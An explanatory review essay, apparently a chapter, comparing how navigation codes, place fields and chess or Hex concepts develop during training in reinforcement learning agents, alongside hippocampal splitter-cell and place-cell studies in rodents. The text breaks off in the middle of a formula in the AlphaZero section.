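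Neuroscientists have faced the same difficulty with "splitter cells", neurons in the hippocampus that fire differently on a shared stretch of path depending on where the animal has come from or where it is going. In the standard task, a rat runs up the central stem of a T-shaped maze and turns left and right on alternate trials. *Temporal context and latent state inference in the hippocampal splitter signal* (Duvelle, Grieves and van der Meer, 2023) reviews dozens of such studies. In one of the earliest, Wood and colleagues found that 94% of the place cells active on the stem fired differently before left and right turns. The figure fell to 67% after they accounted for running speed, head direction and sideways position. The maze agent's code might also shrink if we compared only moments when its position and heading matched.

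The replay also makes it harder to interpret the code as an intention. Liu and Borisyuk describe the sets as capturing the agent's "intent" or "plan", but the recorded path may not be the one the network's own policy would have taken. If the layer encoded only the network's own intention, the sets would become less distinct whenever that intention differed from the recorded path. The code that grows on replayed paths could more simply be a response to the path so far, from which the network can infer where the agent is probably heading.

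Under both controls, the differences between agents trained with different values of p shrank or disappeared. This is partly because high-p agents use the shortcut whenever it is open, so nearly all their pre-entrance episodes contain the purple wall, whereas p = 0.1 agents often take the long path without it. Testing only open episodes removes this advantage, and replaying one agent's actions also removes differences in movement. Liu and Borisyuk conclude that better policies raise the score under normal conditions, in addition to any improvement in the encoding.

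At the end of training, the p = 0.1 agents still missed about half of the open shortcuts. If the differences have shrunk so much that these agents separate the replayed routes about as well as the p = 0.8 agents do, a strong route code is not enough to make an agent use the shortcut.

### The role of landmark-sensitive units

Liu and Borisyuk also asked which units separate the routes. They calculated the route score at late checkpoints separately for units with high landmark sensitivity and for all other units, using open episodes in which the agents followed their own policies. The landmark-sensitive units separated the routes more, even though the purple wall was absent from all these episodes.

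They suggest that landmark-sensitive units may have a general role in advanced navigation or route planning. They also suggest that the landmark score may instead simply pick out units that carry useful information of any kind, since some units in reinforcement learning networks become less informative during training.

Another explanation is the way Liu and Borisyuk selected the units. A skilled agent takes different routes in closed and open episodes, so a high landmark score may only mean that a unit responds to something that differs between the routes, such as heading. Such a unit would also do well on the route score. Restricting the route score to open episodes doesn't fully solve this, because the choice of units already depended on the closed episodes.

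### Predicting the route and causing it

A code can reliably predict the route without helping to choose it. Duvelle and colleagues describe an experiment in which animals normally alternated between left and right, but on some trials had to follow a cue that appeared while they were on the stem. When the cue came late, the animals could still choose the cued arm, but their splitter cells kept indicating the other arm until after the decision. On ordinary trials, the same cells would have seemed to encode the animal's plan.

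Another experiment in their review found many splitter cells on the stem (41–44%) in a version of the task that rats could perform without a working hippocampus. Adding a delay before the run made the hippocampus necessary, but few splitter cells were then found on the stem (4–15%), although others were active during the delay. Some results suggest a closer link to behaviour. Pastalkova and colleagues found that when activity during a delay corresponded to the wrong arm, rats tended to go to that arm. This is still a correlation, and splitter cells are hard to manipulate because no anatomical or genetic marker distinguishes them from neighbouring cells.

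Some animal studies have also found a route code that keeps growing after performance levels off. In mice, Levy and colleagues found that the proportion of reliable splitter cells increased over days when performance did not change significantly. Duvelle and colleagues argue that a route code that grows this way could still help guide behaviour, because a signal may be strong enough to do so long before it stops getting stronger. Likewise, the maze agent's route code could matter for choosing the shortcut even if its late growth made no difference.

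Route codes in animals do not always keep growing late in training, though. Kinsky, Mau and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory-modulated hippocampal neurons persist throughout memory-guided navigation*, used miniature microscopes to follow hippocampal neurons in four mice learning to alternate. Route-dependent activity appeared quickly in the population and then stayed stable. The number of neurons becoming splitter cells peaked several days into training, while the number becoming place cells peaked on the first day. This order resembles the maze agent's, with location first and route later. *Hippocampal CA1 neuronal ensembles efficiently discriminate routes during foraging- and homing-like task* also reports an early plateau. Activity on a stretch shared by two routes became less similar between the routes after the second day, then stayed at about that level of similarity.

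Liu and Borisyuk did not manipulate the route code, so their results show that it accompanies shortcut use, not that it causes it. They propose ablation, disabling units with strong individual codes and checking whether behaviour changes. Because the route code is spread across the layer, and the activity of artificial units can be set directly, researchers could also shift the layer's activity from its pre-shortcut pattern towards its pre-entrance pattern and see whether the agent changes course. Doing this at two million and again at six million steps would test whether the late growth gives the code more influence over behaviour.

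Liu and Borisyuk do not identify the cause of the late growth, but they suggest examining the gradients, the weight changes computed by the training algorithm, once reward has stabilised. They had already used an existing method to compare gradients at frozen checkpoints in the water maze. They measured how closely the gradient for navigation pointed in the same direction as the gradient for one of the additional training tasks, such as naming the wall the agent was facing. To reduce noise, they took the navigation gradient from batches of 25,600 time steps, 16 times the size of a normal training batch. The comparison did not explain why some additional tasks helped more than others. A similar calculation for the actor and critic of a p = 0.8 agent after two million steps could show which of them was still changing the shared layer, and whether a small step along either gradient raised the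 route score.

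## Place fields that move towards reward and then drift

The route code is hard to explain partly because every learning step changes all 64 units of the recurrent layer, and each unit may respond to several things at once. Neuroscientists have built simpler agents in which a short formula gives the effect of each learning step on each unit.

A place cell is a neuron in the hippocampus that fires when an animal is in a particular area, called the cell's place field. John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky discovered place cells in rats in 1971. In a small enclosure, a place cell typically has one field or a few, and the fields of many cells together cover the floor, so the set of active cells shows where the animal is. As a rodent learns to find a reward in a new environment, its place fields cluster around the reward and stretch backwards along the animal's path. Individual fields also keep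 changing after the animal's behaviour has become stable, which neuroscientists call representational drift. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2025), in *A Model of Place Field Reorganization During Reward Maximization*, set out to explain all of these changes with an agent that has units modelled on place cells and learns to earn more reward.

### How the fields learn

In the main task, the agent moves along a track that runs from −1 to 1. It starts at −0.75 and chooses left or right at each step. It earns reward in a narrow zone around 0.5, and a trial lasts at most 100 steps. The first layer has N units, each with a bell-shaped place field. When the agent is at position x, the activity of unit i is

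φᵢ(x) = αᵢ² exp(−(x − λᵢ)² / (2σᵢ²)).

Here λᵢ is the centre of the field, σᵢ is its width, and αᵢ is its amplitude, whose square is the activity at the centre. In most runs, the fields start evenly spaced along the track, with widths of 0.1 and amplitudes of 0.5.

These activities feed an actor and a critic. The critic predicts the value of a position as a weighted sum, v(x) = Σᵢ wᵢφᵢ(x). The actor computes a similar sum for each direction j, using weights Wⱼᵢ, and converts the sums into probabilities. After each step, the agent calculates the temporal difference (TD) error, which is positive if the step turned out better than the critic predicted:

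δₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γv(xₜ₊₁) − v(xₜ), with γ = 0.9.

This error trains the output weights and also the centre, width and amplitude of every field. The centre changes by

Δλᵢ = η · δₜ · (wᵢ + Σⱼ Wⱼᵢgⱼ) · φᵢ(xₜ) · (xₜ − λᵢ)/σᵢ²,

where η is the learning rate. For the direction the agent took, gⱼ is 1 minus that direction's probability, and for the other direction it is minus that direction's probability. The first bracket therefore measures how much the unit's activity raises the predicted value and favours the action just taken.

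Suppose the agent is at 0.5 and receives a reward of 1, and the critic predicts a value of 0.5 both there and at the next position. The TD error is 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.95. Take a field centred at 0.4, just short of the reward, with the usual starting width and amplitude. Its activity is 0.25 × e^(−0.5) = 0.152. If the critic's weight is 0.8 and the actor's part of the bracket comes to 0.2, the bracket equals 1. The last factor is 0.1/0.01 = 10. With η = 0.0001, the centre moves by

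0.0001 × 0.95 × 1 × 0.152 × 10 = 0.00014,

which takes it towards the reward. A field at 0.6 with the same weights would move the same distance in the opposite direction, so it would also approach the reward. Moving closer makes both units more active at 0.5. This raises the predicted value there, which was too low, and makes the action that paid off more probable. After a disappointing step, the TD error is negative and the same fields move away. Once the critic's predictions are accurate, positive and negative errors cancel on average, and nothing pushes the fields in a consistent direction any longer.

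The place fields' learning rate is a hundredth of the output weights'. Kumar and colleagues chose this difference to keep learning stable, and point out that it fits rodents, whose behaviour settles before their place fields do. However, the model can't explain that delay, because the delay follows from the learning rates they chose.

### Crowding at the reward

The first change is a rise in field density at the reward. Kumar and colleagues define density at a position as the average activity of all units there, d(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ φᵢ(x). Density rises if fields move in from elsewhere or if the fields already there grow taller, and both happen in the model. After 1,000 trials, density was already high at the reward, although the agent still spent most of its time near the start. By 50,000 trials, the agent spent more of its time at the reward, and a second, lower peak in density had formed at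 the start. In a two-dimensional arena with an obstacle, density also rose first at the reward, and the increase then spread back along the agent's paths towards its three starting points.

The early crowding can't be a side effect of where the agent spends its time, as a change in the shortcut maze's spatial maps could be. The formula here gives a unit's activity at every position, whether or not the agent goes there, so a change in density has to come from a change in the fields.

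Kumar and colleagues also derived an approximation for the growth in amplitude:

αᵢ(t) − αᵢ(0) ≈ 2(η_α/η_w) wᵢ(t)²,

where η_α/η_w is the learning rate for amplitudes divided by the rate for output weights, here 0.01. A critic weight of 1 adds 0.02 to the amplitude and a weight of 3 adds 0.18. The critic assigns large weights to fields in high-value positions, so the fields closest to the reward grow first and most. A similar approximation for the centres predicts that only fields near the reward move towards it, while the others move towards the start. It fits the simulations well early in training and worse later, especially for fields far from the reward.

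An experiment with mice supports the link between crowding and reward. Krishnan, Heer and colleagues (2022), in *Reward expectation extinction restructures and degrades CA1 spatial maps*, recorded place cells on a two-metre track with a reward near the end. When the mice's expectation of reward fell, the crowding disappeared. Of the 249 cells that lost their fields, 104 had previously had them in the last quarter of the track, whereas the fields of newly active cells were spread fairly evenly. After the reward returned, 67 of 140 newly active cells had fields in the last quarter. In the model, an expected reward that fails to arrive produces negative TD errors and also drives fields away. But the model's fields slide along the track, while many of the mouse cells lost their fields and others gained new ones.

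Agents with more fields showed less crowding, probably because each unit has to change less when many units help correct a prediction. Kumar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Preserving TD-Driven Place-Field Reorganization at Scale*, compared two conventions for adjusting learning rates and outputs to network size. Under one, changes to the fields shrink in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of units, so a network with 100 times as many units shows changes a tenth as large. Under the other, the changes stay the same size as the network grows, and the critic's predictions settle sooner. If the units of a large network hardly change during training, the choice of learning rate may therefore be the reason, and the same task could reorganise them under another convention.

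### Elongation against the direction of travel

As training continues, the fields become wider and their centres shift back towards the start. The fields widen because of the width update, which has the same form as the centre update but ends in (xₜ − λᵢ)²/σᵢ³. The square is never negative, so a positive TD error widens a field with positive weights whichever side of it the agent is on. In the worked example, the field at 0.4 would widen by 0.00014 and move 0.00014 towards the reward.

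The fields shift backward because TD errors move backward along the path as the critic learns. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 on the last step of a path, and the discount factor is 0.9. At first the critic predicts a value of 0 everywhere, so the error is 1 at the last position before the reward. Once the critic has learned to predict a value of 1 there, the error at that position is 0, but the error one position earlier is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. When the critic has learned that value too, an error of 0.81 appears another position back. The fields are attracted to the position where the error occurs, so they move back along the path as it does.

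On the track, a field can widen and move but can't develop a longer tail on one side, because it is a symmetrical bell curve. In the two-dimensional arena, each field can also stretch in any direction. Kumar and colleagues saw fields there lengthen along the agent's path and reorient around the obstacle, with some spanning a whole corridor.

A different learning rule also produces elongation. In the successor representation, each unit learns how soon and how often the agent will visit a certain place from its current location. Fields trained with this rule also widened and shifted backwards, though they stretched much less in the arena. The two models differ most early in training. In the successor model, field density follows the time the agent spends in each place throughout training. In the reward-driven model, density is already high at the reward while the agent still lingers at the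 start location, and only later does it come to resemble the successor model's pattern. Researchers could therefore distinguish the models by recording from the first trials onwards, but might not be able to if they recorded only from well-trained animals.

Yaghoubi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive coding of reward in the hippocampus*, followed the backward shift over weeks in seven mice. A mouse saw a square on one side of a touchscreen, waited, then had to touch the opposite side and run to a port at the back of the box for a milkshake. Of the 225 tracked cells that responded to the reward, 47 (21%) responded earlier and earlier over the sessions, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Of these 47, 28 shifted so far that in later sessions they counted as cells for the screen or for the run to the port. The researchers lengthened the wait whenever a mouse did well, which let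 them separate the effect of experience from that of performance. The share of reward cells fell with the number of sessions but was only weakly related to how well the mouse was doing.

Yaghoubi and colleagues reproduced the shift with a version of the model in which the agent always follows the same path to the reward. The number of fields at the reward rose quickly and then declined slowly, over 1,000 trials, as fields moved back towards the start. The backward shift required a discount factor (γ) above 0.1. With γ = 0.1, an error of 1 at the last position shrinks to 0.1 one position earlier and 0.01 two positions earlier, which is too small to move the fields back.

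This version is a clear case of better value predictions changing a representation on their own. The agent's behaviour and return stay constant from the first trial to the last, but the fields move for as long as the critic's predictions are improving.

### Drift and the noise that produces it

Drift has a different cause. In agents without added noise, performance and place fields were extremely stable after 25,000 trials. These agents still sampled their actions from the actor's probabilities, so their experience and learning updates kept varying from trial to trial, but that variation wasn't enough to make the fields drift.

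To produce drift, Kumar and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a mean of zero to every field's centre, width and amplitude at every time step. The standard deviation of the noise set the noise level. They compared the fields at trial 25,000 with the fields at later trials, up to trial 200,000, mainly using the population vector correlation. This compares the activity of all units across the track at two points in training, and is 1 if every field has stayed the same.

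With more noise, the correlation fell faster. Performance remained fairly stable up to a noise level of 0.001 and became highly unstable above it. A noise level of 0.0001 is about as large as the learning update in the worked example, and the noise acts at every step. If a trial takes 40 steps, the 175,000 trials contain 7 million steps. Over that many steps, random steps of 0.0001 would typically move a centre 0.0001 × √7,000,000 ≈ 0.26 from its original position, or more than two and a half starting widths. At 0.001 the distance would be 2.6, which is longer than the track. Learning has to counteract noise of this size wherever it would harm performance.

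Kumar and colleagues computed how similar the layer's activity was at each pair of positions, and found that this pattern of similarities changed more slowly than the individual fields did. This can happen because different sets of fields can produce the same similarities. If two units had fields that were identical except for location, and those fields swapped places, each unit's map would be completely different, but any two positions would be exactly as similar as before. The output weights would still have to change to produce the same output, because they belong to particular units.

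At noise levels of 0.0001 and 0.00025, tall fields changed less than short ones. Tall fields also tended to have larger output weights, so a random shift in one would disturb the agent's behaviour more and produce larger errors, which would push the field back. At a noise level of 0.001, this correction no longer kept tall fields more stable, and they changed more than short ones. They also changed more without any noise, presumably because learning acts most strongly on them.

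Adding the noise to the actor's and critic's weights instead did not reproduce the effect. Performance, the similarities between positions and the individual fields all changed at similar rates, so the fields could not drift far without behaviour changing too.

The model therefore explains drift less fully than it explains crowding and elongation, which both follow from learning to earn reward. Kumar and colleagues produced drift by adding noise, and showed that the agent can keep performing well while its fields change. They do not establish where such noise would come from in an animal, but they name fluctuations in dopamine, in firing and in the choice of actions as candidates. Noise without a preferred direction also poorly explains why the shortcut maze agent's route code grew steadily, since random changes would be as likely to weaken the code as to strengthen it. Theories in which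 noisy learning drifts towards flat solutions, where small weight changes barely affect performance, at least give the change a direction.

### What the changes contribute to learning

Kumar and colleagues tested how useful each kind of change was by training some properties of the fields and freezing the others. Agents with 16 frozen fields levelled off at a return of 33 per trial, the lowest of any group, and agents that could adjust all three properties reached the highest return. Learning speed was the number of trials an agent needed to average a return of at least 45 over 300 trials. Adjustable widths improved both return and learning speed the most, followed by adjustable amplitudes.

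Adjustable centres did not significantly improve performance, and agents with both adjustable centres and adjustable amplitudes were slower and less successful than agents with adjustable amplitudes alone. The movement of fields towards the reward is perhaps the most striking change in the model, but it contributes least to performance, so seeing only the crowded fields could easily lead researchers to conclude that the agent needed them there.

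The advantage of adjustable fields also disappeared in larger networks. An agent with 128 random fields could find suitable output weights without changing the fields. Agents with only eight fields learned about as fast if they could adjust those fields, which suggests that reorganisation mainly helps when units are scarce.

Noise helped agents adapt when the target moved. Agents with 128 fields had to find a target that changed position every 50,000 trials, from 0.5 to 0.0, 0.75, −0.25 and back to 0.5. All agents learned the first two positions equally well, but those without noise struggled with the remaining three, including the return to 0.5. Performance improved as noise increased to 0.0005, then declined at 0.001. In the arena, agents without noise failed to find a way round an obstacle after it moved, and a noise level of 0.00025 worked best.

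Kumar and colleagues suggest that noise keeps agents from getting stuck in poor solutions, and that drift may have this function in animals too. Their experiment supports the claim about noise more directly than the claim about drift. Noise makes the fields drift while the target stays in place and helps the agent when the target moves, but the drift before the move may contribute nothing to the recovery afterwards. One could test this by adding noise to some agents only before the target moves and to others only after. For animals, Kumar and colleagues propose speeding up or slowing down drift and measuring how well the animals learn new targets, though they acknowledge that this would be difficult.

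The model can't explain why the shortcut maze agent's location maps formed before its other codes. The model's agent receives its exact position at every step, and its units have place fields before the first trial, so learning only rearranges an existing location code. To explain how such a code forms, we need an agent that starts from what it sees.

### An agent whose place fields have to emerge

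Lin, Yiu and Leibold (2025) built an agent of this kind in *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator*. The agent moves through a simulated three-dimensional maze of 19 by 19 tiles, with walls on 15% of them. The walls all look alike, so views from places far apart can be similar. The agent starts each episode at a random place and has up to 900 actions to reach an invisible target.

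An image-processing network, trained beforehand and frozen, turns the agent's view into a list of numbers. A trainable layer reduces the list to 16 features and suppresses all but the strongest signals, so each feature is active only about 2.5% of the time. This imitates the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus where few cells are active at once.

Each feature sets off its own sequence of units. In a small version with six units, a feature that appears now activates units 1 to 3. At the next step units 2 to 4 are active, then units 3 to 5, and so on until the activity runs off the end. Activity late in the sequence therefore indicates that the feature appeared a certain number of steps ago. The full agent has 71 units per sequence, or 1,136 in all. Their connections are fixed, and training adjusts only the layer before the sequences and the layers after them, which lead to the actor and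 the critic.

None of these units receives the agent's position, but some can come to indicate it. If the agent always walks the same way after passing a certain corner, "20 steps since the corner" corresponds to one place. If it wanders, the same unit may be active almost anywhere within 20 steps of the corner. Units late in the sequences had broader fields than early ones. The most informative units became active about 16 steps after their feature.

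Lin and colleagues divided training into six epochs and examined the agent at the end of each. Its paths became stable after four or five epochs. Between the fourth and fifth checkpoints, it learned to get round an obstacle near the right edge of the maze. From then on, wherever it started, it usually went to the bottom right corner first and then to the target.

Over the same period, the 16 features became less correlated with one another, so their combined activity distinguished places better. A growing minority of units in every layer carried a lot of spatial information, and the place fields gradually stopped moving between checkpoints. Because the connections within the sequences are fixed, these units' fields can only have changed because the features or the agent's paths changed. Lin and colleagues recorded the agent on its own paths, so they can't say how much each contributed. Their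 results are consistent with the early smoothing of the shortcut maze agent's location maps, which may also be partly due to more regular journeys.

Lin and colleagues also report that the activity patterns kept changing after performance levelled off, which they place at the fifth or sixth epoch. The last regular checkpoint was at the end of the sixth epoch, so they had at most one interval between checkpoints in which to see such a change. This is much weaker evidence than that from the shortcut maze agent, whose route code kept growing over four million steps.

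When the target moved to the bottom left corner, the agent adapted within about 50 million frames, whereas it had needed roughly 350 million to perform reliably in the original task. Many place fields shifted, but the activity patterns changed less than they had during the original training, so the agent kept part of what it had learned about the maze.

To test whether the spatial units affect behaviour, Lin and colleagues shuffled the output weights of 32 units in the first layer after the sequences. Shuffling the weights of the 32 units with the least spatial information made no difference, but when they shuffled those of the 32 with the most, the success rate fell by 4.9% and the average journey grew from 1,065 frames to 2,794. So the agent relies on those units, but perhaps not because they encode location. A unit's spatial information score is Σᵢ pᵢaᵢ log₂(aᵢ/a), where pᵢ is the share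 of time the agent spends in area i, aᵢ is the unit's average activity there, and a is its average activity overall. Doubling a unit's activity everywhere therefore doubles its score. The units with the highest scores may just have been the most active, and shuffling the weights of active units would do more damage whatever they encoded.

Lin and colleagues also replaced the fixed sequences with other kinds of memory. One agent used an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network that learns what to store and what to forget. Another used a recurrent network with fixed random connections. The LSTM agent had about as many trainable weights as the sequence agent, and both were tested with the sparse features and with dense ones, made by removing the suppression of weak signals. The table shows the share of episodes in which each agent reached the target.

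| Memory | Sparse input | Dense input |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequences | 86% | 71% |
| LSTM | 56% | 93% |
| Fixed random network | 51% | 78% |

The sequence agent needed about 174 million frames to reach 80% success with sparse input, and the LSTM needed about 136 million with dense input. So the best type of memory depends on the input. Sequences preserve rare, reliable signals for a long time, while an LSTM can combine many weak ones.

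The dense-input LSTM agent was the most successful, yet its units had no compact place fields, so an agent can evidently learn to navigate well without anything like place cells. The LSTM agent's paths converged less before reaching the target, which Lin and colleagues interpret as a strategy closer to visual search. The shortcut maze agent has a trainable recurrent layer and dense input, which makes it more like the LSTM agent than the agent with sequences. Many of its smooth location maps covered regions as broad as the whole corridor, so they aren't necessarily place fields.

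## The order in which AlphaZero learned chess and Hex concepts

Chess gives researchers far more concepts to look for than mazes, which offer little beyond locations, landmarks and routes. Players have spent centuries naming the features that matter in a position, and programmers have turned many of them into formulas. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) to a superhuman level by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Researchers can therefore probe its network at successive checkpoints to see which human concepts develop without human examples, and in what order.

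### Learning from its own games

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network outputs a probability p for each move and a value v, which predicts the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Monte Carlo tree search then uses these outputs to look ahead. It follows one line of play after another from the current position, favouring moves that the network rates as probable and moves that have led to high values so far. The share of visits each move receives gives a new set of probabilities, π, which usually favours better moves than p does. AlphaZero chooses its moves from π. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

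L = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ,

where z is the final result of the game. The first part pulls the value towards the result, and the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search.

AlphaZero's two training targets, the search's move probabilities and the game's result, both change as it improves. If the network gives a move a probability of 0.1 but the search spends 600 of its 800 visits on it, the target for that move is 0.75. Once the network has moved towards this target, the next search starts from a better guess, so it can look further ahead and may find an even better move. The results change because they depend on how well both sides play. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, argue that this mostly affects early positions. In Connect Four, the first player can force a win from the empty board, but a weak player often fails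 to. A few moves before the end, the result is usually the same whoever is playing.

### Probing every layer at many checkpoints

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained AlphaZero on chess for a million steps, each using 4,096 positions. Every 1,000 steps, the latest network replaced the one generating the self-play games. The main part of the network has 20 layers, each with 16,384 units, or 256 per square of the board.

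They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. Many came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that evaluates a position by adding up scores for features such as material (the pieces each side has), mobility and king safety. They wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. They trained a sparse linear probe for every concept, layer and checkpoint. The training penalized large weights, so each probe relied on relatively few units.

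The probes used the same positions from human games at every checkpoint, so the inputs stayed constant while AlphaZero's play changed. In Sokoban, where the concepts depended on the agent's own behaviour, Bush and colleagues had to collect new episodes at each checkpoint. Human games, however, may contain positions AlphaZero rarely reaches, especially early in training, when it plays almost at random.

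For concepts with a range of values, the score is

r² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average).

A score of 0.75 means the probe's squared error is a quarter of what guessing would produce. For yes-or-no concepts, McGrath and colleagues rescaled the accuracy so that 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is always right.

"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" presents the scores for each concept in a "what-when-where plot", a grid with training steps along one axis and layers along the other. The scores for one layer over training show when the concept becomes readable there, and the scores across layers at one checkpoint show where the network computes it. If the score rises over several layers, the network computes the concept gradually. If the score is high in every layer from the start of training, as it is for the number of pieces a player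 has, the probe can get the answer from the input, so the plot gives no information about learning.

### The chess timeline

A readable concept may still have no influence on how AlphaZero judges a position. McGrath and colleagues therefore also tried to predict the network's value output from the concepts, using

v̂ = tanh(Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ + b),

where cⱼ is the score for concept j and wⱼ is its weight. They fitted the weights again at each checkpoint. A large weight means that the network's value tends to rise and fall with that concept. The table combines these weights with the probe scores and the network's preferred opening moves.

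| Training steps | Probe scores | Weights in the value prediction | Opening moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Piece counts readable from the input | None learned | All 20 first moves about equally likely |
| 10,000–30,000 | Stockfish's total score becomes more readable after 16,000 | Material gains weight from 16,000 | Little change until 25,000 |
| 30,000–60,000 | Many concepts start to rise around 32,000 | King safety, threats and mobility count from 32,000 | Standard openings take over |
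| 60,000–130,000 | Total score passes 0.75 in the middle layers by 64,000 and levels off at 128,000 | Piece values settle near the conventional ones at 128,000 | Gradual refinement |
| 130,000–1,000,000 | Changes in some concepts | Piece values stay near the conventional ones | Refinement continues |

AlphaZero went through most of the sequence in the first 13% of training. It learned material first, as do human beginners, who learn that a rook is worth about five pawns and a queen about nine. Space, the amount of territory a player controls, gained a small weight only late in training. A change in these weights may not reflect a change in the network, because the concepts overlap. A player with more pieces usually has more mobility too, so some of the weight can shift from one concept to the other even if the network still computes both in the same way.

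AlphaZero's choice of opening moves changed abruptly during training. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the combined probability of Black's four most familiar replies to 1. e4 (moving the king's pawn two squares) rose from about 20% to 80%. White's 1. e4 became established within about 10,000 steps. The network's uncertainty about White's first move fell from 4.32 bits (equivalent to 20 equally likely moves) to between 2.76 and 3.02 bits (seven or eight moves) at the end of three training runs. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes how AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, also favoured different corner openings in Go at different stages of training.

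AlphaZero didn't always settle on the same openings. In the Ruy Lopez, a well-known position, two of four training runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, while the other two gave a different reply at least 86%. Chess theory rates the replies as about equally good, so the preferred action can differ without much effect on the expected result, as at the junction with two equally long paths. The concepts were more consistent, and a second training run produced very similar plots of them.

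Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and co-author of the study, compared games between successive checkpoints before he saw the other results. He thought the 16,000-step version lost to the 32,000-step version because it misjudged material during exchanges. He also thought the 64,000-step version handled king safety better than the 32,000-step one, and that the 128,000-step version was better at judging which attacks would work. The order he described, with material before king safety, matches the order in the weights.

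Kramnik also suspected that AlphaZero learned tactics, which depend on short forcing sequences, before longer-term positional skills. To test this, McGrath and colleagues had checkpoints play 1,000 games from tactical openings and 1,000 from quieter, positional ones. Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, AlphaZero gained 365 Elo points (the standard rating scale in chess) in the tactical openings and 343 in the positional ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, it gained 152 points in the tactical openings and 123 in the positional ones. The differences are small, and positional openings produce more draws, which make it harder for the stronger side to show its advantage. McGrath and colleagues call the evidence circumstantial.

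The levelling off around 128,000 steps may partly reflect the training schedule. The learning rate dropped to a tenth of its original value after 100,000 steps, and dropped again after 300,000, 500,000 and 700,000. Smaller updates would slow any change in the network, whether or not it had finished learning the concepts. Repeating the run with the first drop at 200,000 steps would show whether the plateau also comes later.

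### A concept that becomes harder to read

Stockfish's "imbalance" score rates the combination of pieces each side has, beyond their total value. In AlphaZero's later layers, this score became harder to read with a linear probe after about 100,000 training steps. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network may compute imbalance in its early layers, use it, and then either discard it or encode it in a form the probe can't read. Threats were also easiest to read in an early layer of the trained network and harder to read in later ones.

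AlphaZero may also have developed its own way of valuing material. A probe measures agreement with Stockfish's formula, so its score falls if AlphaZero moves away from that formula, even if AlphaZero's evaluations improve. The value predictions fit this explanation, since imbalance had only a small negative weight.

The largest errors of another probe, which predicts Stockfish's total score, also suggest that AlphaZero and Stockfish evaluate positions differently. McGrath and colleagues looked at the 12 positions where the probe most overestimated Stockfish's score for White. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's search handles such exchanges separately, so its scoring formula can ignore them, while AlphaZero's network has to predict some of them.

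Other concepts become clearest late in training. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) cites the bishop pair in McGrath and colleagues' plots as an example. Whether a player still has both bishops is a simple fact about the board, yet it is easiest to read from the network's middle to late layers very late in training. The network evidently had access to this fact throughout training but came to represent it more clearly.

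Like the maze agent's route code, these late changes continue after the main period of learning. But the probe plots show them against training steps, not playing strength. Showing that they continued after AlphaZero stopped improving would require matching them with a period when its rating was flat.

### In Hex, use comes before encoding

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) tested both whether AlphaZero's network encoded a concept and whether the agent could use it. They studied about 20 checkpoints of an agent trained to play Hex on a 9 by 9 board. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, each trying to connect two opposite edges of the board.

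One of the nine concepts Lovering and colleagues studied was the bridge. Two pieces form a bridge if two empty cells each touch both of them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can fill the other, so the pieces are effectively connected. For each concept, the researchers made 2,500 boards with and without the pattern and trained linear probes to tell them apart. As a control, they also trained probes on boards whose cells had all been rearranged in the same way, which kept the information but destroyed the patterns. They then subtracted the control probes' accuracy from that of the original probes.

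For each concept, they also made 100 test boards that the agent could win only by using the concept. In a bridge test, the opponent fills one of the two cells, and the agent loses unless it fills the other.

The agent began to improve on the behavioural tests about halfway through training and could use the bridge reliably about 60% of the way through. It started passing the tests with search before it could pass them using only the network's move probabilities. Probe scores improved later than behavioural test scores, and both levelled off near the end of training. Lovering and colleagues dated a concept's first improvement to the checkpoint where its score had risen 5% above its starting level.

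The agent can use a concept before its network has learned it because search helps choose each move. For example, when the opponent has just filled one cell of a bridge, the network might give the saving move a probability of only 2%. The search tries other moves and finds that they lead to a loss. It eventually tries the saving move, finds a win, and spends most of its remaining visits there. The agent plays the right move even though its network hasn't learned the pattern. That move then becomes a training target, and after enough examples the network learns to suggest it without search.

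The test boards suit this process because the game is nearly over and a short search can reach the actual result. In the middle of a game, the search relies on the network's values, so it is less likely to find something the network can't already judge. The comparison of dates is also imprecise, because a 5% rise in passed tests isn't equivalent to a 5% rise in probe accuracy, and the network may have encoded a concept earlier in a form that a linear probe missed.

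The ladder concepts, patterns that run along the edges of the board, were an exception to the usual order because probes could detect them before the agent could use them. But the control probes also did well, so the early scores are probably weak evidence of what the network had learned.

The agent also never fully learned to avoid useless moves. At the end of training, in 25% of the relevant tests, it still made a move that couldn't affect the result, and probes for patterns involving such moves scored lower than most. AlphaZero has no discount factor, so a slow win earns the same reward as a fast one, and wasting a move in a won position doesn't reduce that reward.

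The Hex results suggest one way a representation could keep developing after performance levels off. If search already finds the right moves, the full agent may play no better while its network is still learning to find them without search. This can't explain the maze agent's growing route code, because that agent has no search.

### New concepts from old checkpoints

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) used AlphaZero's training history to look for chess ideas that people might not know. They took two versions of AlphaZero rated 75 Elo points apart and kept the positions where the two preferred different moves. Because both versions were strong players, AlphaZero probably learned whatever separates them late in training.

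In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with weaker lines it had considered. They then looked for the sparsest direction v in the network's activity that satisfied

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t,

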